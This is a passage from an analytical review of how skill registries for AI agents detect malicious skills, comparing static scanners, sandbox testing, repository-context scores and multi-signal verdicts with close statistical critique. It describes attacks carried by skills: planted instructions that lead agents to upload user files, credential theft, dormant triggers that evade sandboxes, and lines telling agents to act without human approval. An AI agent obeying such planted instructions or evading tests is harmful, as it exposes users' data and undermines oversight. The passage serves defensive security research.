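| Cisco's scanner, rules only, medium severity or above | 261 (17.4%) | 19 (1.3%) | 47.3% |
| ClawVet | 756 (50.4%) | 296 (19.7%) | 89.3% |

The measure can mislead if it appears beside the recall for all flags, as it does here, because a registry that blocks only severe cases also blocks fewer attacks. When Yang, Fu and colleagues counted only high and critical flags from the rules-only version of Cisco's scanner, false alarms fell from 261 to 19, but recall fell from 47.3% to 6.7%. A fair comparison would pair SkillGate's block-grade rate of 0.20% with the share of attacks it flags at the same severity, which may be well below 76.9%.

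### Why field scans measure precision but not recall

A team can measure a scan's precision by reading the skills it flagged. To measure recall, the team also needs to know how many malicious skills the scanner passed, and those are scattered among more than 100,000 that nobody has reviewed. This is a serious problem for the second view because a scanner can also shorten its list of flagged skills by missing more attacks, as the ready-made scanners tested in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) did.

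Wang and colleagues measured recall only on their benchmark, not in the large scan. They point out that the benchmark consists of attacks that people had already discovered, many of them fairly explicit. Recall may therefore be lower than the measured 92% on attacks that nobody has found yet. Yang, Fu and colleagues did not run a field scan. They know exactly how many of their 150 handmade attacks SkillGate missed, but warn that its recall may differ on attacks in real registries.

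Etteib and colleagues compared two scans of the same collection, one using Locate-and-Judge and the other using the full text. They report 83% recall for Locate-and-Judge, but that figure covers only the malicious skills that at least one scan found. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts, gives a rough estimate of how many both scans missed. Locate-and-Judge found 59 of the 81 malicious skills that the full-text scan found, or 73%. If the scans missed skills independently, the 109 malicious skills that Locate-and-Judge found in all would be about 73% of the total. The total would then be about 150, including about 19 that both scans missed.

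The real number is probably higher because both scans used the same judge and could therefore miss the same attacks. If recall was only 52%, as in the laboratory, the collection would contain about 208 malicious skills. Comparisons with other scanners have a similar weakness. In a reviewed sample of 65 malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge detected 62 and SkillSpector 13. But the reviewers drew that sample from skills that Locate-and-Judge or its judge had flagged, so it could not include malicious skills that only SkillSpector flagged.

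In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) searched ClawHub for skills that all its scanners had rated clean but that told the agent to do something many organisations prohibit, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. The search matched 705 skills, 506 of them from a single publisher. They read 100 of the matches and found that 92 did contain such an instruction, but none of the 92 showed signs of malicious intent. Attacks therefore seem to be rare in this group, but the result doesn't show how common they are among other kinds of skills that scanners passed.

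### What it would take to measure recall

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the passed skills. If reviewers read *n* of them and find nothing malicious, they can be 95% confident that the malicious share is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to the 149,488 skills that MalSkills passed and assumes that the 400 confirmed cases are correct.

| Minimum recall to establish | Maximum number of missed malicious skills | Passed skills to read, if none proves malicious |
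|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | about 1,100 |
| 80% | 100 | about 4,500 |
| 90% | 44 | about 10,100 |

If the reviewers found even one malicious skill, they would need a larger sample to establish the same minimum. Reading 4,500 passed skills would be about seven times as much work as reading the 620 flags, and would take one person less than three months at the pace of Li and colleagues' manual review. A large registry could do this occasionally, though probably not after every change to its scanner.

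Stratified sampling could reduce the work. Reviewers divide the skills into groups, read more from the groups where they expect the most cases, and weight the results by group size. Sanko and Tian used this method in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) to study instructions that reduce human oversight, such as telling an agent to proceed without approval. They used 36 phrase patterns to find candidate lines, sampled lines from each type of phrase, and labelled them by hand. In a test set of 400 lines, 61 reduced oversight. SkillSpector with a language model caught 46% of these (95% confidence interval 34% to 58%).

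The interval is wide even with 61 cases. Sanko and Tian found that many because about 13% of their candidate lines reduced oversight. A random sample of 400 skills from the collection that MalSkills scanned would contain only about one of the confirmed malicious skills.

To find more, a registry could concentrate on passed skills that came close to a flag, such as those that matched a rule before the language model cleared them. It would still have to read some skills that raised no suspicion. SkillGate's word search, for example, missed 15 of the 150 test attacks, so the judge never saw them. Suppose a registry had 100,000 such skills and its reviewers read 1,000. Each malicious skill they found would represent about 100 in the group, so finding one more or one fewer could greatly change the estimate of recall.

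## The third view: call a skill malicious only when it has been seen to misbehave

A weather skill that sends its API key to the weather service can look much like a skill that steals the key when a scanner only reads the files. People who hold the third view think suspicious files are a reason to test a skill, but they want a registry to call it malicious only after someone has run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and recorded a harmful effect, such as a stolen key arriving at an unknown address. The registry can then show the publisher a log of what the skill did. This method misses malicious skills that behave well during the test.

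Liu, Chen and colleagues applied this rule to 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, which first appeared in February 2026 and is also known as *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They counted a skill as malicious if it showed harmful behaviour, such as credential theft or hidden functions, and the way it was built pointed to deliberate abuse rather than a bug.

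### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues first used static analysis to decide which skills to run. They searched for 14 patterns, including code that reads API keys, commands that download a script and immediately run it, and instructions hidden in comments. They used GPT-5.2 to help find manipulative instructions. The search matched 4,287 skills.

The researchers ran each of these in a Docker container, a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Monitoring tools recorded its network traffic, file changes and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). The researchers also planted fake API keys and login keys in each container, so that they could see if a skill sent one to an outside server. They set the skills going in three ways:

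- They called each skill through the entry points that its documentation described.
- They gave it inputs that GPT-5.2 had written from its description, covering a typical use, an unusual one and an adversarial one.
- They ran it three to five times with different inputs, in case the behaviour appeared only on some runs.

Each container had a 60-second time limit. In that time, 762 skills produced at least one runtime indicator: a fake key leaving the container, a connection that the documentation didn't mention, disguised code unpacking itself, or an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights.

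Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762. They read the logs, inspected the code, compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation, and gave a verdict with a confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers called it malicious with a confidence of at least 2.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of these that the reviewers confirmed |
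|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a static pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Showed a runtime indicator | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 100% |

The sandbox raised the share of malicious skills on the list of suspects more than fivefold, but reviewers still cleared four out of five skills on it. Most of the cleared skills were legitimate tools for sensitive work, such as credential managers and kits for testing a network's defences. After the sandbox showed a suspicious effect, someone still had to decide whether it suited the tool's purpose.

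Liu and colleagues report that the reviewers agreed 94.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89, and had to resolve nine disagreements. These figures can't all describe the 762 skills, because 94.5% agreement would leave about 42 disagreements. That agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.89 only if chance agreement is 50%, as when each reviewer calls half the skills malicious, but here they confirmed about a fifth. The reviewers may well have agreed closely, but the kappa seems to come from a smaller or more balanced group.

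### How far to trust the 99.6%

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their pipeline on a test set of 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. They compare this with a precision of at most 1.1% for Cisco's scanner, which they use to represent static analysis alone.

The 99.6% precision looks like an arithmetic slip. The researchers divided the test set into five parts and found an average of 0.6 false positives per part, or three in all. Even if the pipeline caught all 150 malicious skills, its precision would be 150 / 153, or 98.0%. Dividing 150 by 150.6 gives 99.6%, but that combines the malicious skills from all five parts with the average number of false positives from one.

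A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the test skills using the pipeline's own results, so a high score mostly shows that the pipeline repeats its earlier answers. They drew the malicious skills from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed, and the benign ones from the 94,093 in which the static search had found nothing. The benign half therefore left out the hardest cases, which are harmless skills that look suspicious when they run. The researchers also replaced 12 benign candidates because the reviewers disagreed about them.

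The comparison with static analysis is also uneven, because the 1.1% applies to the whole collection, where 0.16% of skills were confirmed as malicious, while half of the test set was malicious. Three false positives among 150 benign skills is an FPR of 2%. At that rate, even with perfect recall, precision across the whole collection would be only about 7%. This calculation shows how much of the gap comes from the mix of skills, but it doesn't predict the pipeline's precision, because the benign test skills were unusually easy. The rise from 3.7% to 20.6% in the table is a better measure of what the sandbox added.

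The registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of a report, and eventually removed or delisted all of them. Liu and colleagues also cite this as independent validation, but they had sent the maintainers evidence against each skill, and neither registry ran a scanner of its own. The maintainers had little reason to keep a skill that security researchers had told them was malware, so they might have removed harmless skills on a similar report. When Yang and colleagues later relabelled the 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious.

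### Triggers that did not fire

A sandbox can miss an attack that runs only under certain conditions. One of the confirmed skills, Stealth Ops, downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, is on a company's live server and is running outside working hours. A one-minute test in a new container is unlikely to meet all three conditions.

To estimate how much the pipeline had missed, two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that matched a static pattern but were never confirmed. They classified 93.2% as having dormant triggers, such as a 24-hour delay or a check for a particular kind of machine, that the 60-second runs had not set off. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools. The remaining 1.9% were attacks that the pipeline missed because they store something in one session and use it in a later one.

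The implied recall depends almost entirely on what the 93.2% means:

- If only the last group is malicious, the pipeline missed about 78 attacks among the 4,130 skills. Its recall on skills that matched a pattern would be 157 / (157 + 78), or 67%.
- If the skills with dormant triggers are malicious too, it missed about 3,930, and its recall was less than 4%.

Neither estimate includes attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

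An appendix to the paper calls the 93.2% "dormant malware", which supports the lower figure. If that label is right, though, about 95% of the skills that matched a static pattern would be malicious, and there would be little need for a sandbox to correct static analysis. It would also conflict with the paper's report that most of the 605 skills the reviewers rejected were benign tools. Those 605 are 15% of the unconfirmed skills, so benign tools from that group alone should make up more than 7% of the sample, but the researchers found only 4.9% in the whole sample. Chance could explain that gap only if almost none of the 3,525 skills that had shown no runtime indicator were benign tools.

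The sample also has no category for ordinary skills that matched a pattern by accident, and there must have been some. One pattern, in the simplified form that the paper prints, matches any line in which "always" or "must" comes before "run", such as "Always run the tests". Elsewhere the paper says only that the unconfirmed skills include an unknown number of dormant threats.

These accounts fit together best if the researchers counted every conditional step that the sandbox had not reached, harmful or not. The 93.2% would then show how little of a skill a one-minute run exercises, and the pipeline's recall would remain unknown. Liu and colleagues call the 157 a lower bound, which is correct on either reading.

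Some attacks don't show up in testing even when testers know what to look for. *MalSkillBench* generated malicious skills, had a coding agent run each one in a sandbox, and kept only those that did the intended harm. Of the attacks placed in code, 94.5% passed this check, but only 75.8% of those written as instructions did. Some of the rest probably would never have worked, but others might have succeeded with a different agent or request. Attackers can also write skills that do nothing when they detect signs of a container.

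### SkillSentry: the same task with and without the skill

A log can show that something harmful happened without showing that the skill caused it. Hossain and colleagues also call a skill malicious only when a log records a harmful act that they can trace to the skill. They test skills with both ordinary and adversarial requests. After an adversarial request to one social-media skill, the agent scheduled ten background jobs in 29 seconds, each set to repeat every minute. The skill, the request or a mistake by the agent may have caused this.

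Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, deal with this problem by treating each test as a controlled experiment. Their tool, which they released in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. It works out which files, services and actions the advertised task requires. A skill can't widen this list by asking for more permissions.
2. It reads the skill's files for behaviour that may go beyond the list and plans a test for each case. A language model discards any plan that the files don't support.
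3. It builds two simulated environments. One contains only what the task needs. The other, called a honey world, adds a decoy that might set off the suspected behaviour, such as a fake credential or private file.
4. It runs the task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it, from the same starting state.

SkillSentry discards any effect that also occurs without the skill. For each remaining effect, it checks that the action was completed, that something in the skill's files explains it, and that the advertised task doesn't need it. For example, if an agent says it deleted a file, SkillSentry checks that the file is gone. If SkillSentry can't reach the suspected behaviour, it reports the test as unresolved, not the skill as safe.

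According to its files, a skill called oura-briefing asks the user before deleting temporary files. skill-vetter, which reads a skill's files without running them, relied on that claim and passed the skill. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without giving permission. The decoys disappeared only when the skill was active, and a second run gave the same result. This proves that the skill deletes files without asking, but not that its author meant harm, since a careless programmer could have left out the check. SkillSentry looks for effects beyond the advertised task, while Liu and colleagues also require signs of deliberate abuse.

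Li, Ying and colleagues tested SkillSentry on three benchmarks. HarmfulSkillBench contains only harmful skills, so it gives no FPR.

| Benchmark | SkillSentry recall | SkillSentry FPR | skill-vetter recall | skill-vetter FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench | 99.5% | – | 89.0% | – |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 4.2% | 97.5% | 49.5% |
| MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% | 98.7% | 3.9% |

The skill-vetter figures are for the version that runs on the OpenClaw agent. SkillSentry clearly did better on SkillTrustBench, where it caught nearly as many harmful skills as skill-vetter with less than a tenth of the false alarms. On MalSkillBench, skill-vetter caught more attacks than SkillSentry and raised only a few more false alarms, without running the skills. This is notable because the benchmark's generated attacks had all worked in a sandbox, which should suit a tool that runs skills. If 1%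 of skills were malicious, SkillSentry's rates on the two mixed benchmarks would give a precision of 19% and 29%, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

Running a skill helped much more when attackers had disguised it. Li, Ying and colleagues rewrote harmful skills using four methods that changed their appearance but kept their behavior the same. SkillSentry's recall was 98% to 100% on three of the methods and 76% on the fourth, while skill-vetter's was 22% on one and below 3% on the others. A rewritten skill that steals a file still has to send it somewhere, and SkillSentry can record that however the instructions are worded. SkillSentry's FPR in these tests ranged from 0% to 18%.

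The researchers also tested SkillSentry with parts removed. Without the analysis of the skill's files, it raised no false alarms on the mixed benchmarks, but its recall was 8% on SkillTrustBench, 4% on MalSkillBench and 2% on HarmfulSkillBench. Ordinary tasks almost never triggered the hidden behaviour, so running a skill works well only for checking an existing suspicion. The percentages for the mixed benchmarks are consistent with samples of about 25 harmful and 25 clean skills from each, so they are imprecise, but the drop in recall is too large to be chance.

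Removing the check that an action was completed raised the average false positive rate on the mixed benchmarks from 3% to 34%. Removing either the comparison runs or the check on whether the task needed the effect raised it to 10%. This supports the third view's central claim that evidence of actual effects clears many harmless skills that look dangerous.

SkillSentry still depends heavily on language models to determine what the advertised task requires, simulate the environment, write the tests and interpret the results. When one model wrote the tests and a different one judged them, the average score fell from 94% to 74%. Two models can evidently produce different judgements about what a skill is allowed to do, even with a complete record of its actions.

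### A hybrid that also counts blocked actions

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) describes a three-layer system that relaxes the rule. The first layer uses 58,674 rules to search the skill's files for suspicious code. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 uses the skill in a Docker container for up to 300 seconds, while monitors record network traffic, system calls and file changes. Claude is told to skip any dangerous step and to note what it skipped and why. In the third, a group of language-model agents examines the evidence from the first two layers and gives a verdict.

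A skipped step can't produce a harmful effect, so the system gives credit for intent as well as action. Each suspicious pattern from the sandbox gets 40, 70 or 100 points according to its severity, and the system multiplies this by a factor for the quality of the evidence. The factor is 1 for something that the skill actually did, 0.7 for an unexecuted step that appears in the skill's own files, and 0.45 for a danger that only the agent's commentary mentions. The system then combines the patterns:

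raw score = min(100, highest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)

The bonus ranges from 0 to 15 points, depending on how many independent pieces of evidence agree. The threshold for malicious behaviour is 35. A severe danger that only the agent mentions would score 45, but the system caps such claims at 25. An unexecuted step of medium severity that appears in SKILL.md scores 70 × 0.7 = 49, which is enough by itself, so a skill can reach the threshold without doing anything harmful. A strict supporter of the third view would not accept this.

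Truong-Le and colleagues tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. They kept the same reasoning agents and changed only the evidence the agents received.

| Evidence given to the reasoning agents | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
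| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record was the only addition that improved both recall and the FPR by itself. With only the static findings added, the agents flagged far too few skills. The full system had a recall of 85% and an FPR of 8.3%. Cisco's scanner with a smaller language model caught the same number of malicious skills, 68, but flagged 40 benign ones.

With only 60 benign skills, the true FPR could plausibly be between about 4% and 18%. At an FPR of 8.3% and a prevalence of 1%, about one flag in eleven would be correct. Truong-Le and colleagues took half of their malicious skills from MalSkillBench, which again favours a system that runs skills. Two-thirds of their benign skills came from a public list that nobody had checked for security, so a few of the false alarms could be real attacks. They also ran each skill only once, and another run might have recorded different behaviour.

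In one false alarm, the final layer overrode the sandbox. A research tool called research-lookup installed software with a vendor's script and used an API key to reach the service it was built for. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, and the report described the installation as harmless. The reasoning agents still gave the tool a final score of 92 and called it malware.

### What it costs to run a skill

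Li, Ying and colleagues timed SkillSentry and several scanners on the same 200 skills from SkillTrustBench.

| Tool | Average time per skill | Input tokens per skill |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static rules only | 2.4 seconds | 0 |
| skill-vetter on OpenClaw | 21.8 seconds | about 3,100 |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 47.7 seconds | about 15,700 |
| SkillSentry | 119.5 seconds | about 188,000 |

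SkillSentry took about 50 times as long as static rules and used about 60 times as many input tokens as skill-vetter. It was faster on samples from the other two benchmarks, at 52 and 78 seconds per skill. At its slowest rate, about two minutes per skill, one machine would take about 118 days to test the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues crawled from ClawHub, while static rules would take a little over two days. Testing the four million skill files on SkillsMP would take about 15 years. A registry could spread the work over many machines, but it would still have to pay for the tokens, about 16 billion for ClawHub alone.

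Truong-Le and colleagues timed only the final layer of the hybrid system, so its total running time is unknown. That layer took a median of 109 seconds on a cluster of eight A100 graphics processors, and the sandbox run before it can take another five minutes. A longer time limit would give delayed attacks more chance to appear, but extending each run from one minute to ten would multiply the sandbox time by up to ten and still miss a program that waits 24 hours.

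Most groups save computing time by running only the skills that already look suspicious. Liu and colleagues processed all 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one 64-core server, an average of 2.6 seconds per skill, because more than 95% were never run in a container. Hossain and colleagues run a skill only if their language-model judge and a separate scanner have both flagged it.

*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a narrower use of the sandbox: researchers test individual findings there and leave the classification of skills to static analysis. If static analysis finds a route for a skill to read a private login key and send it out, the researchers put a fake key in the sandbox, and a model prompts the agent with a legitimate task that should lead it along that route. The run shows whether the suspected theft can happen. This takes much less computing than exploring every skill, and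 a dormant trigger is more likely to fire because the testers know what they are trying to set off. As in any cascade, though, the sandbox can't catch an attack that the first stage missed.

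## The fourth view: judge a skill by the project it belongs to

Most scanners examine only a skill's folder. But a skill usually sits inside a GitHub repository with a project's code, documentation and history, which may explain behaviour that looked suspicious. A skill that reads a cloud password and contacts a server is alarming by itself, but much less so inside a well-documented tool for managing that cloud service. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want a registry to check whether a flagged skill fits its project before calling it malicious.

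*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a scan of its library of skills for researchers produced 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from three rules that flag packages that both read an environment variable (a setting stored outside the code, often an API key) and make a network call. The maintainers treat this pattern as a systematic false alarm, because a skill needs its own key to call its own service. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a similar problem in a scan of 138,133 skills, where the highest risk scores went mostly to legitimate security tools.

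Most of the evidence for this view comes from *Malicious Or Not* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, March 2026), which tested whether the surrounding repository could clear such flags.

### Fail rates from 3.79% to 41.93%

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills: 16,755 from ClawHub, 125,919 from skills.sh, 3,923 from Skills Directory and another 91,583 from a search of GitHub. The collection excludes 21,800 skills that the registries still listed but had disappeared from their repositories. Some of these may have been malicious skills that someone had already taken down.

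The researchers gathered the verdicts that ClawHub and skills.sh displayed and ran two more scanners themselves: Cisco's scanner, using only fixed rules and code analysis, and GPT-5.3, which answered 25 questions about each skill's behaviour.

| Registry | Scanner | Skills scanned | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | OpenClaw's own scanner | 14,244 | 41.93% |
| ClawHub | GPT-5.3 | 16,424 | 38.8% |
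| ClawHub | VirusTotal | 12,213 | 36.20% |
| ClawHub | Cisco | 16,745 | 16.74% |
| skills.sh | GPT-5.3 | 52,577 | 27.28% |
| skills.sh | Cisco | 52,577 | 14.04% |
| skills.sh | Gen | 62,163 | 13.76% |
| skills.sh | Snyk | 46,414 | 7.69% |
| skills.sh | Socket | 56,695 | 3.79% |

The scanners did not all cover the same skills, which may explain some of the spread. But they also disagreed about the skills they had in common. On skills.sh, only 33 of 27,111 skills were flagged by all five scanners.

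Holzbauer and colleagues describe these as the rates at which scanners classify skills as malicious, which makes the scanners look worse than they are. Most flags are less severe. In ClawHub's verdicts from the end of May, Koc and colleagues counted 25,504 skills rated suspicious and 206 rated malicious.

### Labelling a repository by its worst skill

A registry could also apply a much cruder rule and treat a whole repository as malicious if any skill in it has a flag. Holzbauer and colleagues show that this works badly. On skills.sh, at least one scanner had flagged 12,004 of 62,219 skills (19.29%). This count can't include GPT-5.3, which flagged more than that by itself. The flagged skills were spread across 3,878 of 8,451 repositories (45.89%), so the rule would treat nearly half of the repositories as malicious.

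The increase follows from simple probability. If each skill has an independent chance *p* of a flag, the chance that a repository with *k* skills contains at least one flagged skill is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 19.29%, the formula gives 47% for a repository with three skills, 78% for one with seven, which is about the average, and 88% for one with ten. The real figure is lower than 78%, probably because flags cluster in some repositories and many others hold only one or two skills.

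The rule penalizes large, well-known projects most. Among repositories with more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), 50.76% contained at least one flagged skill. Their skills were flagged only slightly more often than average (21.44%), but these repositories held about 15 skills each.

### How the context score works

For the context test, Holzbauer and colleagues started with skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged at high or critical severity and GPT-5.3 had given a risk score above 3 out of 5. The same skill can appear in several repositories, so they counted skill-repository pairs and found 8,153. They drew 3,000 at random from the pairs that had usable context. They failed to download the repository for 113 of these, which left 2,887.

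Each combination received two scores. For the codebase score, a language model judged whether the project's subject matched the skill's purpose, whether the project's code did what the skill described, and whether the documentation supported that use. The metadata score came from the repository's age, size, recent activity, stars, forks (copies that other users make to work on) and reported issues. The researchers then combined them:

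context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

They gave the codebase more weight because they consider a close fit between skill and project better evidence of legitimacy than the repository's maturity. They also subtracted a penalty if the repository looked suspicious despite an apparent fit. If a skill appeared in several repositories, they averaged the scores from the three most relevant repositories.

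For example, a repository with a codebase score of 65, about the average in the study, and a metadata score of 30 would get 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30 = 54.5. At least 28 of those points don't depend on fit, because the codebase score includes 40 points for any repository that the model judges non-malicious, and 0.7 × 40 = 28.

The model's input included only a small part of each repository. It contained up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README (the project's introductory page), plus up to 100 lines from each of three other files. About 94% of the repositories had a README, but only 66% had any code to compare with the skill.

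The check is cheap because it reads so little. An average case used 6,725 input tokens and 125 output tokens, which cost about $0.0097, or $0.0021 when the model provider could reuse text it had already processed. The whole sample cost about $24. SkillSentry used about 28 times as many input tokens per skill.

### 15 of 2,887 flagged cases

After the context check, 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious. This is a share of cases that two tools had already flagged, not of all skills, and the paper's abstract makes the two easy to confuse. 0.52% of the whole collection would be about 1,240 skills, while 0.52% of the 8,153 flagged combinations is about 42.

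A case remained suspicious only if the model judged the repository itself to be malicious, so a skill could be cleared even if the project did not explain its behaviour. The project's subject was less than a medium match for the skill in 28% of cases, and its code was less than a medium match in more than 60%, yet the check cleared 99.5% of all cases. For many skills, then, the evidence was that the model saw nothing malicious in a few hundred lines, which is weaker than finding a legitimate reason for the credential access or network call that had raised the alarm.

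The metadata added little. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the repositories of flagged skills with 1,500 random ones from the same mix of sources and found similar ages, sizes and popularity. This could be because nearly all the flagged skills were harmless or because malicious repositories look like any other new, small project. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What 18 benign repositories can rule out

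Reviewers manually checked 18 available repositories and found all of them benign. If these were a random sample of the 2,872 cases that the check had cleared, up to about 15% of the cleared cases, or roughly 440, could still be malicious at 95% confidence (0.847^18 is about 0.05).

A more realistic rate would be even harder to detect. Liu and colleagues confirmed that 3.7% of the skills that matched their static patterns were malicious. If the same share of cleared cases were malicious, 18 random repositories would all be benign about half the time. To show that the malicious share was below 0.52%, reviewers would have to check about 575 cleared cases and find none malicious.

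The rate from Liu and colleagues also gives a rough check on the main result. Their skills, like those in the context test, came from public GitHub repositories. At 3.7%, the 2,887 flagged cases would have included about 106 malicious ones, not 15. Without the 85 skills from a single publisher, the estimate falls to about 50. The two teams selected suspicious skills with different tools, so the gap could come from a difference between the samples. It could also mean that the context check cleared dozens of real attacks.

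Holzbauer and colleagues present the score as a supplement to scanners, meant to help users decide whether to trust a skill. They acknowledge that, to control the cost, they limited how much of each repository the model read, and that checking every skill daily would still be expensive. They also could not find the labelled test sets that earlier studies had promised, so they could not compare their method directly with others. This view most needs a test on known malicious skills, which would show how many attacks the check wrongly clears.

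### A malicious skill in an ordinary-looking project

An attack that Liu and colleagues confirmed shows how a context check could fail. The attacker copied a legitimate 484-line skill for making presentations and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script. The script silently uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A repository built around this skill could have a sensible README and working code for making presentations. The model reads at most 200 lines of the skill's own text, which is less than half, and the harmful script might not be among the three other files it reads.

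An attacker can also write the whole project to fit the skill. The publisher of the 85 skills used a single template and changed the visible parts to impersonate a different brand in each skill. A repository full of such skills would have a consistent subject and matching documentation. Agreement between a skill and its project is good evidence only if the attacker didn't control both.

Popularity is also easy to fake. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) identified 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns between 2019 and 2024, and found that most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware. One repository had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. Its README described a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. Sellers often offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. Since 43.4% of the repositories in the context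 study had no stars, one batch would put a malicious project ahead of many honest ones.

Openly hostile repositories seem to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search for hidden text aimed at AI agents in the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created during one week of October 2026. A language model flagged 459 distinct passages, and the researchers reviewed them all and found no attacks. This supports the claim that most projects are harmless. But if attackers rarely put anything hostile in READMEs, a clean README provides little evidence about the scripts.

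### Skills without a project, and skills with several

Holzbauer and colleagues excluded every ClawHub skill from the context test because ClawHub hosts the files itself, so there was no repository to examine. This removed the registry with the highest fail rates, where Wang and colleagues found 230 of their 400 confirmed malicious skills. Holzbauer and colleagues also excluded about 100 skills that each had a repository to themselves, since there was no surrounding code to compare. An attacker could avoid a context check by publishing in either way, so a registry would need a rule for skills that have no project.

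Attackers do use registries that link to GitHub. In the same month, Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory. At least 32 of these were on skills.sh or Skills Directory, since at most 230 came from ClawHub. By the end of May, according to Koc and colleagues, ClawHub publishers could submit a skill either as an uploaded bundle or through a linked source, and ClawScan used the skill's origin and metadata along with the scanner results. Some ClawHub skills may therefore now have enough context for this kind of check.

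Other skills belong to too many projects. Half of the 3.8 million skill files in *GitSkills* are exact copies of another. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the files' edit histories to reconstruct how skills spread between repositories, and found that most copying is of whole catalogues rather than single skills. A catalogue's README and code may reveal almost nothing about a particular skill in it. Where an installer had recorded a skill's source, the reconstruction identified the same source only 26.7% of the time. When the two differed, the reconstruction had usually identified a catalogue instead.

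The project behind a listing can also change hands. skills.sh and Skills Directory send users to GitHub for the files. If a developer renames their GitHub account, an attacker may be able to register the old name, recreate the repository and serve different files through the old link. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven repositories open to this takeover, including one skill with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names to prevent this. A registry that clears a skill because of its project would have to repeat the check whenever the repository changed.

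Seddik's work suggests that information about projects can also help decide which repositories people should review first. He trained a model on copying before April 2026 to predict which repositories others would copy from. Reviewing the 100 repositories it ranked highest and removing their high-risk skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. "High-risk" refers to what a skill can do, such as run bundled programs, so the result doesn't show how many malicious skills the reviews would stop. But using project information this way doesn't require a registry to assume that a skill is harmless because its project looks ordinary.

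## The fifth view: publish several signals and not one verdict

A skill's project is only one source of evidence about it, and its text, code and sandbox behaviour may each reveal something different. People who hold the fifth view want a registry to run several scanners that examine different things and to show users what each one found. They also want a middle tier between clean and malicious for skills that may be legitimate but need a closer look before anyone installs them.

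Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, made this case in May 2026. Antivirus engines detect known malware, but they can't determine whether an instruction gives an agent too much authority. Static rules detect dangerous commands but not the reason for them. SkillSpector compares a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, but it can miss malware in the bundled files. A registry that relied on only one of these scanners would miss everything that scanner misses.

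Two ClawHub skills illustrate the case for a middle tier between clean and malicious. The first, granola, copies the user's meeting notes to local files using the login token from the user's desktop session. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score, 100, but ClawHub rated it clean because the skill does this openly and for its stated purpose. The second, roku, controls a television device and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It also accepts commands through Telegram and a local channel without clear access control, and its documentation doesn't properly disclose this. ClawHub rated it suspicious. With only two categories, the registry would have had to rate a colleague's skill malicious or rate it clean and leave the problem unreported.

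### How ClawHub combines the evidence

In May, ClawHub checked every new version of a skill with static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector before listing it. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan then weighed their results along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The static rules most often found dangerous command execution (1,428 skills), access to credentials in environment variables (1,298) and secrets written into the files (1,219). With each verdict, ClawHub publishes a Skill Card showing who published the skill, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

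The public documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* scanner lists 64 patterns and explains the risk score. A critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. The scanner multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts, and advises against installing any skill that scores above 50. Four medium findings in a skill with a script are therefore enough to exceed that threshold (4 × 10 × 1.3 = 52). One of them can be a missing permissions field in a skill whose code has detectable capabilities.

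On ClawHub, this advice doesn't block anything by itself. OpenClaw mentions one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings that ClawScan rated only suspicious. So ClawHub issues a single verdict, but it also publishes much of the evidence behind it.

A user can learn more from that evidence than from the verdict. *EdgeOne ClawScan* is ClawHub's audit page for a security-scanning skill, which is separate from the registry's own judge despite its name. The page describes the skill as mostly transparent, but warns that it asks to store a memory that would affect later skill installations in all the user's projects. It advises users to decline unless they want this effect, and explains how to turn off the skill's lookups to Tencent. A user who saw only "suspicious" or "clean" would not know that they could use the skill and refuse the risky part.

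### What has changed since May

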